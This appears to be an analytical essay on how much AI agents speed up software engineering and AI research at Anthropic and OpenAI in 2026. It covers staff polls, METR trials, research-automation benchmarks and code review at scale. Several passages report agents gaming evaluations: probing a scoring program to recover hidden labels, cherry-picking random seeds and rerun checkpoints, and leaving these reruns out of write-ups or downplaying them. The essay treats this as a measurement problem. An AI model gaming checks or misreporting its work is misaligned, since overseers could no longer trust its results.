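Some readers still treated the amount of code as a measure of productivity. *RSI Is the New AGI* introduced the paper as a record of gains in software-engineering productivity. Fortune noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. That would give the company a reason to publish impressive numbers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also said they were too high.

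### How often Claude finishes the job

Anthropic also sorted Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on the open-ended problems 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies an earlier rate of about 26%.

Another Claude model marked the sessions. It passed a session only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. This standard fails a session in which the engineer corrected Claude once and then got exactly what she wanted, but it can pass one with a bug that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed. Anthropic doesn't compare the model's marks with people's marks for the same sessions. It warns that the pass rate can change when the mix of work changes, and engineers probably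 try harder problems on a better model.

A rise in Claude's success rate from 26% to 76% can save an engineer a lot of time. For example, a task might take her ten hours by hand, or one hour of explaining and checking if she gives it to Claude. If Claude fails, she does it herself. At a 26% success rate the expected time is 1 + 0.74 × 10 = 8.4 hours, which is hardly worth the trouble. At 76% it is 3.4 hours, so she works almost three times as fast. These savings depend on her recognising Claude's failures.

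### The staff poll

In March 2026 Anthropic asked its staff how much more they produced with AI. The June paper reports that the median answer from 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have produced without any AI model.

Anthropic describes the method in section 2.3.5 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks. It polled staff informally on Slack, the workplace messaging service, asking them to compare their output over the past week with what they would have produced without any model. They were to count only core projects their team would have worked on with or without AI. They could answer that their output was 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 or more times as much. Anthropic told them a quick estimate would do, and asked people who hadn't made real use of Mythos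 Preview to skip the question.

Four was not one of the available answers. The median of 130 answers is halfway between the 65th and the 66th, so it is exactly four only if 65 people chose three or less and 65 chose five or more. In the system card, Anthropic instead calls the figure a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers. If five people answer 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20, the geometric mean is about 4.1 and the median is 3. "Around four" could therefore describe a typical answer of three or of five.

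Anthropic first reported the result in the system card for Mythos Preview, saying that it took the number seriously but not giving the question it had asked. Greenblatt objected that readers couldn't tell what the number meant. On one reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. If Greenblatt believed that, he would expect fully automated coding in 1.3 years rather than about four. He thought it very unlikely, and guessed that well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

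The Opus 4.7 card gives the wording he wanted and Anthropic's doubts about the result. People volunteered for the poll, so enthusiasts may have answered more often than others. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain about the number, partly because many employees had moved to different kinds of work as the models improved, which makes it hard to imagine a week without AI for comparison. In June it added that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. The poll should also be compared with that quarter's 5.8-fold rise in lines of code, not the eightfold one, so the staff's estimate was about two-thirds of the rise.

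A larger survey suggests that estimates depend heavily on what people are asked. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied, so its sample is no more random than Anthropic's.

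Seven people estimated a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed before.

### Timing people instead of asking them

METR had learned this from the same early-2025 trial that Kwa's figure for AI's extra lines came from. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. METR chose at random which tasks could be done with AI. With enough tasks, this spreads the hard ones evenly between the two groups, so any difference in time should come from the AI.

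Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They were using the models of early 2025, so the slowdown is little evidence of how AI affects developers in 2026. Their misjudgment is more worrying for Anthropic's poll, because they were skilled and knew their projects well, yet still got the direction of the effect wrong.

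METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, making them about 1.22 times as fast, and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both groups included a slowdown of up to 9%. The range for the returning developers also included a time saving of up to 38%, which would make them 1.6 times as fast.

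METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

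Holding back a few tasks can hide the whole effect. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts three of them to an hour each and doesn't help with the other seven, her total falls from 100 hours to 73. But if she keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure no saving. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

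Developers may be better at judging which tasks suit AI than how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Even the developer who gained the most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

METR (2026) also used records of agent sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 to estimate time savings. It estimated that work done with Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats those numbers as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, because people use the agent where it helps most, and finishing one task ten times faster doesn't mean they create ten times the value.

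Neither trial tested Mythos Preview, so they can't rule out a much larger gain at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. METR's proposals for better trials include giving every developer the same fixed tasks and having each one work either always with AI or always without it.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers also plan, attend meetings and wait for experiments. If AI speeds up only the coding, the rest of the job limits the total gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in the 1960s about machines that split a calculation between several processors.

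Call the time for the whole job 1, and let *p* be the part of it that goes on coding. If coding becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With coding at 40% of the job and eight times faster, the new time is 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, and 1/0.65 is about 1.54. If coding took no time at all, the other 0.6 would remain, so the gain can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

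| Coding as a share of the job | Gain if coding is 8 times faster | Gain if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Faster coding alone could produce the fourfold gain reported in the staff poll only if engineers spent about 86% of their time coding. If they spent 40%, they would also have to do everything else three times as fast. That is conceivable, because Claude also helps with analysis and writing, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that Claude writes code quickly.

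Anthropic cites the law in the June paper and says it has seen one sign of it: human code review has become a new bottleneck.

### How engineers can merge eight times as much

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Under that assumption, an engineer who does her old job 1.54 times as fast merges only 1.54 times as much code. Even if writing code took no time, she would merge at most 1.67 times as much. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must be producing far more code per plan and per meeting than before. The size of the gain depends on how much that extra code is worth.

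Kwa estimates its worth with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. With coding at 40% of the job, it is

value of the work = (amount of code)^0.4 × (amount of everything else)^0.6.

Each doubling of the code then multiplies the value by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32%. Eight is three doublings, so if everything else stays the same, the uplift is 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Kwa instead assumes that coding was half the job, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

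The formula assumes that researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before. If extra code is of little use without more planning, they should spend less of their time coding, and merging eight times as much code would have required coding about 23 times as fast for 17% of their hours. If code can easily replace other work, they should spend more of their time coding, and the same output would have required coding about 4.8 times as fast for 83% of their hours. These two cases give uplifts of 2.75 and 2.91, so the estimate barely changes.

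This stability is partly luck. The effect of the assumption is roughly proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, where *M* is the factor by which code output rose, and this is zero when *M* is about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. Anthropic could still narrow things down by publishing how its researchers divide their time, since 17% and 83% would be easy to tell apart.

Claude probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for wordy code as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code than they should because coding with an agent is fun.

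Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55 uplift is harder to reconcile with the line count. He made it in April, just after the quarter when output was 5.8 times the old level. On Kwa's simplest formula, that rise would mean an uplift of 2.4. An uplift of 1.55 corresponds to only 2.4 times as much of the same kind of code as before. For Greenblatt to be right on that formula, more than half of the code merged that quarter would have to be padding or add almost nothing.

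### Work nobody would otherwise have done

Some of the extra code may well have added little. Anthropic says its people use Claude for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

The estimate is plausible, since it allows a little over one working day for each fix. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, which suggests that it didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. They were clearly worth the effort of making them with Claude. Their value lies somewhere between the two, so counting them as four years of output would exaggerate the gain.

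METR (2026) generalizes this into a rule that the uplift in value is at least the uplift on the tasks people did before AI and at most the uplift on the tasks they do now.

Suppose an engineer spent 40 hours a week fixing bugs before AI. With AI, she fixes the same bugs in 20 hours, so her uplift on old tasks is 2. She spends the other 20 hours building dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Her whole week's work would have taken 240 hours without AI instead of 40, so her uplift on new tasks is 6.

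The true gain lies between those numbers. She could have spent her last 20 hours fixing another 40 hours' worth of bugs, so if she chose well, the dashboards were worth at least that much, and her output is worth at least twice what it was. But she never built dashboards by hand, so an hour spent doing that was presumably worth no more to her than an hour of fixing bugs. Her week is therefore worth at most 240 hours' worth of bug fixes, or six times the old level.

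Anthropic's poll was meant to measure the lower end of this range, since it asked only about projects the team would have done anyway. If the staff had answered that question accurately, four would be a cautious estimate of the gain in value. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think instead about their current work and how long it would take by hand. In that case four is nearer the upper end, and the engineer with the dashboards would have answered "5", the closest option to six.

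## April to October 2026: whether AI can do the research as well as the coding

An AI company improves its models by running experiments, and somebody has to decide which ones to run. Suppose a team suspects that its model writes badly because the training text contains thousands of copies of the same web pages. Someone writes a program that removes the copies, trains one small model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, and compares them. Choosing this experiment also takes work, because someone has to think of duplicate pages before twenty other possible causes, decide that small models are a fair test, and judge whether the difference justifies a month of computing on a large model.

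Anthropic's count of merged lines measures part of the coding and none of the research. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several outside groups studied how well AI does both. Models did extremely well when a person had fixed the goal and a computer could easily score every attempt. They did much worse when they had to invent a method as good as the best human one, or decide for themselves what would make a good answer.

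### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives the same test to every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

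At 52 times the speed, an hour-long training run finishes in about 69 seconds. Anthropic warns that the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains Claude, so a model would find much less to fix there.

The gap between 4 and 52 also looks larger than it is, because speedups multiply. Two fourfold improvements make code run 16 times as fast, and a third makes it 64 times. Mythos Preview's result is therefore equivalent to slightly less than three fourfold improvements. Anthropic doesn't say how much faster a person would make the code in a week. Comparing models is more informative because they all face the same task, and by that measure Claude improved enormously in eleven months.

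*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the outside AI company Prime Intellect, describes a similar test on a problem that people had already competed to solve. The task is to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needs 2,600. Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times in total, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a recipe that needs 2,726 steps, which closes 82% of the gap to the best human recipe. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

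Fable 5 took almost nine days to get that far, and had closed only 41% of the gap after 24 hours. Results also vary a lot by chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so the 82% is a best result rather than a typical one.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and the best ones did better by testing them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried ideas that had failed before the recipe changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Deciding what to retest is a kind of research judgement, so within a fixed goal, the best models already do some of the choosing of experiments as well as carrying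 them out.

### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

Anthropic's most impressive result comes from a project in which agents designed all the experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe this project, which studied a small version of a problem people may one day face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A weak model takes the place of the person and labels the better answer in each pair of chatbot answers, making many mistakes. A stronger model then learns from those labels. The aim is to get the stronger model to judge as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

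The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the weak teacher picks the better answer 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23%. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, training models and posting their findings to a shared forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours, their best method recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

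The agents had 800 hours, or twenty 40-hour weeks, while the two researchers had about two weeks between them. The researchers also tuned existing methods, whereas the agents were free to invent new ones. Even so, $18,000 is cheap for twenty weeks of skilled research, and a company can run agents in parallel much more easily than it can hire people.

People still chose the problem and how to score it. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own answers, and progressed more slowly.

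The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that returned only an overall score. An agent could still work out the correct label for one pair by submitting its predictions twice, changing only its answer for that pair, and seeing which version scored higher. Agents did this for the pairs they were least sure about. Some also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

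Because of this, results on data the agents hadn't worked on matter more than the 97%. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming problems. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, the larger of which has about 4 billion weights. On Sonnet 4 it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they set the test up poorly, and one failed test of one idea is weak evidence. But an idea helps Anthropic build a better Claude only if it works at that scale, and none of the agents' ideas from this project has been shown to do so far.

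### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested more directly how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposed step or the researcher's was better.

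Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because there were only 129 moments, each figure could be off by eight or nine points in either direction. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

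Suppose that every decision a researcher makes belongs to one of these two groups, and that a share *d* of them are detours. The model would then win

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time. This reaches one half only when *d* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong on two decisions out of three before the model matched them overall. Most real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clear successes, and Anthropic didn't test those, but it seems unlikely that the model would win half of them all together.

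Letting the judge see the outcome probably exaggerates both results. A judge that has seen the outcome will mark down a researcher's sensible step if it happened to lead nowhere, and will favour the researcher if the step happened to work. The second set of moments rules out the worry that a Claude judge simply favours Claude's suggestions, because the models would then have won far more than 20% there.

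A model with this record could already be useful as a second opinion. But a researcher in the middle of an investigation doesn't know whether she is on a detour, so she can't tell whether to expect good advice.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents

Anthropic's tests gave models set problems, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its researchers' daily use of agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference to a few people who are comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them more hesitantly.

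On the chart that Willison described, the median researcher's spending rose from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June. Before June, the research organisation's agents together worked fewer hours than its people. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked.

Spending on agents measures research input, not output. A researcher who sets ten agents on the same problem and keeps one answer spends ten times as much for a single result. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but it had acquired many more chips since then, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

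OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Its six groups run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

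High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote. This is limited evidence that they did little planning, because OpenAI measured the amount of text. Someone can cancel a project in one sentence, while the code to run it might take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

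Agents also needed help with longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic would have marked many of those as failures, since it counts a session as a success only if the user made no corrections. The two companies' success rates therefore can't be compared.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Such an intern does experiments that someone else has chosen, and in June Anthropic placed Claude at roughly the same level.

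### Two papers by agents, and two rejections

Both companies were describing their own products. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set up an outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents had to do a whole research project. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and had it write its own paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't have memorised the answer or looked it up.

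One question was about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first scored 2 and the second scored 1.

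The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help beyond a fix for a bug in the program that ran them. Before the results came in, 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, saw weak results and gave up. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no good method existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap",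 since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

The agents could have known that their papers were poor, because their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach, even though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

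Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts to train AI to do better research. But the AI reviewer in the study reviewed only bad papers, so it might reject good ones too.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent spent its $3,000 in about two days instead of leaving it unused. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it would do in frontier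 AI research.

The human authors had worked for months, while the agents had six days. More time probably wouldn't have helped the agents much, since they didn't use all the time they had. Still, most researchers couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either. The study shows that an agent can't yet replace a good research team on an open question, but it doesn't show how an agent compares with a person who has the same deadline.

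### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had finished training too early for the technique to be in their training data. Each was given a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but no internet access.

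On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Owen (2026), in the longer report of the same name, puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, which the shorter article treats as no improvement.

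Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method does nothing but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the method will seem to work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out.

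This makes the agents less valuable to a company, because a person has to check everything they report. The cheating also depends on the test. Prime Intellect had seen models exploit random variation in earlier runs, so it accepted a record only if the average of eight runs, with random settings that the model couldn't change, beat the target by a safe margin. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, even in their rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because their agents were writing papers and had no single number to push up.

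Epoch also tried newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but these had probably seen the paper during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original technique, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the paper.

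In these later runs, the models had the idea and still couldn't get its full benefit. This is evidence against the view that AI has mastered carrying out experiments and lacks only ideas. Anthropic's claim that Claude matches skilled people at a well-specified experiment may hold for many experiments, but getting a new training method to work involves many small decisions that no published description spells out.

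Epoch's test has used only one technique so far, and the limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 could have lowered its score. The limits can't have disabled the model entirely, since it came first in Prime Intellect's contest.

### The newest models

AI companies have since replaced all the models in these tests. The latest evidence on ordinary research work comes from Epoch, which gives models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models and four others all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

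Epoch's work differs from Anthropic's because Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may also need so much fixing that a person would rather start over. The scores could rise quickly, though. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed every task he gave it.

### Why models can win some of these tests and lose others

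Part of the explanation is that the AI was compared with different kinds of human work, and an AI can beat an expert's first attempt without matching an expert's best work. Mythos Preview beat what a skilled person does in four to eight hours. Opus 4.6 agents beat what two people did in a week with existing methods. The agents lost to a record that people had refined through open competition, to a published technique, and to papers that had taken months.

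How easily an agent can check its ideas also matters. Suppose that 2 out of every 100 ideas for improving a model are good. An agent that can test all 100 reliably will find both, even if it has no sense of which are promising. If it has to rely on judgement that is right 80% of the time, it will accept an average of 1.6 good ideas and 19.6 bad ones, so only about 8% of the ideas it accepts will be good. If its judgement is right 99% of the time, about two-thirds will be good. Anthropic's speed test and weak-to-strong project let agents test almost everything. The agents in Kirgis's study had to rely on their judgement, and Epoch's agents had a score but misused it.

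How much this matters for Anthropic's progress depends on which kind of work improves a frontier model. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes incrementally, as researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this incremental work. Anthropic puts setting directions at less than a tenth of the work. If it is 5% and Claude does the rest, each person could direct 20 times as much research as before. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

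But 20 times as much research would also need far more computing, unless each experiment used less. Companies try ideas on small models because large ones are so expensive, and somebody has to predict which results will hold up at full size. The weak-to-strong idea did not. More agents make that prediction more valuable, because they propose experiments faster than a company can add chips. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

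## September and October 2026: how Anthropic tests and reviews code it no longer writes

In May 2026 Anthropic was merging about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, a single codebase that holds many projects. By September it was merging more than 30,000, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). If people spent ten minutes reading each change, that would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

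Review was already a problem in March, when code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Anthropic called it a bottleneck in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), and its customers said the same, adding that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. According to company figures summarised by the Korean blogger panicdev in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #95* (2026), only 16% of Anthropic's own pull requests got a substantive review before it had an automated reviewer, so in most cases the tool wasn't replacing a careful human reading. With the automated reviewer, the share rose to 54%.

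### The path of one change

Claude Code has its own codebase outside the monorepo, and Claude writes about 90% of it. Wang describes how a change to it gets from Claude to users. If the broken export button were part of Claude Code, the fix would go through these steps:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reads the changes.
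2. When the pull request opens, continuous integration (CI) starts. This is a system that automatically runs a set of checks on every proposed change. It tests the fix on several platforms and confirms that the program still builds. A failed check blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the author sees those that survive the vote. A separate review looks for security flaws. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge.
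4. A classifier, which sorts changes by risk, decides whether the fix needs approval from nobody, one person or two.
5. The fix joins a merge queue, which runs the checks again on the latest code with the fix included. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together, for example if one renames a function and the other starts using its old name.
6. The fix goes out behind a feature flag, a switch that lets the team turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees get it first, and then customers get it in stages. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag, repairs the code or reverts the change, which means taking it back out.

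A small fix like this could reach customers without anyone reading it. But changes to billing, the automatic updater and the CI files always need approval from a person, as the programmer paddo (2026) notes in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. That person often does little of the work. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that by July, Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent also commonly makes the correction when a check fails or a reviewer comments.

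Anthropic says in *Claude on call* that every pull request has a named human owner and every change requires approval. In Claude Code's codebase, at least, the approval doesn't have to come from a person.

### When testing can't keep up

Chen explains in *Streamline your CI testing with Datadog Test Impact Analysis* that a codebase usually gains tests as it grows, so running all of them on every small change keeps getting slower. The computing required also grows with the number of changes, so a company with ten times as many changes and three times as many tests would need 30 times as much computing to run every test on every change.

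Companies avoid this with test impact analysis, which runs only the tests that a change could affect. A selection service records which parts of the code use which others. If someone edits the export code, the service looks up everything that depends on it and runs the tests for those parts.

*Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs at Anthropic grew 25-fold in six months, and that the company patched its selection service three times before finding a sustainable solution.

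The map also has to be up to date. At 30,000 merges a day, a new change lands about every three seconds. If the program that updates the map falls ten minutes behind, the map is missing about 200 changes. One of those might have made the billing page use the export code. If someone then breaks the export code, the service finds no connection to billing in the map and skips the billing tests. The tests that do run all pass, and the fault gets into the codebase. The consultancy VirtusLab warns in *Incremental test selection (only changed paths)* that wrongly skipping a test is the dangerous error, since running an unnecessary one only wastes time.

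Anthropic has also had tests silently stop running, though for a different reason. One evening a colleague told the engineer on call that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. The colleague turned the flag off, and within minutes Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping those tests were gone. Claude is now the first responder to CI failures and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. But tests that don't run produce no error message, and in this case a person noticed the problem first.

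Anthropic reports that as merges per day grew more than tenfold, its version control system, the software that stores its code, became the biggest bottleneck in development. The company spent five months moving to one it had built. Amdahl's law predicts bottlenecks like these.

Agents can also waste testing capacity by writing bad tests. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes a night when about a dozen pull requests for his social app, most of them written by OpenAI's Codex agent, set off 49 failed CI runs. The runs failed because agents had written tests that relied on brittle made-up data, which nobody was responsible for maintaining, and not because of anything in the pull requests.

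### What automated review would have caught

Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude, to see how useful its automated reviewer is. It found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users if it had read every change.

That is a better result than it sounds, because these bugs had already got past the engineers and the checks of the time, which had presumably stopped many easier ones. According to panicdev's summary, the tool's false positives were under 1%, so it apparently didn't catch the bugs by flagging nearly everything. The result is weaker evidence about Claude's own code, because Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote.

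The reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic doesn't say what they were, but some bugs are hard to find by reading a change. A database query might be fast with test data and far too slow when a million people use it at once. A company has to rely on releasing changes in stages and undoing them quickly for bugs like that.

Catching a third of the bugs also does little to offset the growth in changes. If a company merges 12 times as many changes, each as likely as before to cause an incident, it will have 12 times as many incidents. A reviewer that prevents a third of them would still leave eight times as many as before. To keep the number of incidents level, the new checks would have to prevent 11 of every 12, or about 92%. The share needed is probably lower, because many of the extra changes may be small and safe.

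A bug from March 2026 shows what tests and reviewers have to anticipate. To make idle sessions resume faster, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete Claude's older reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour. It was supposed to do this once, but it did it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that this was one of three faults in Claude Code's own software, rather than in the models, behind two months of complaints from users. A test of only the first reply after the break would have passed, because deleting the reasoning at that point was intended, so someone had to think of testing the second reply too.

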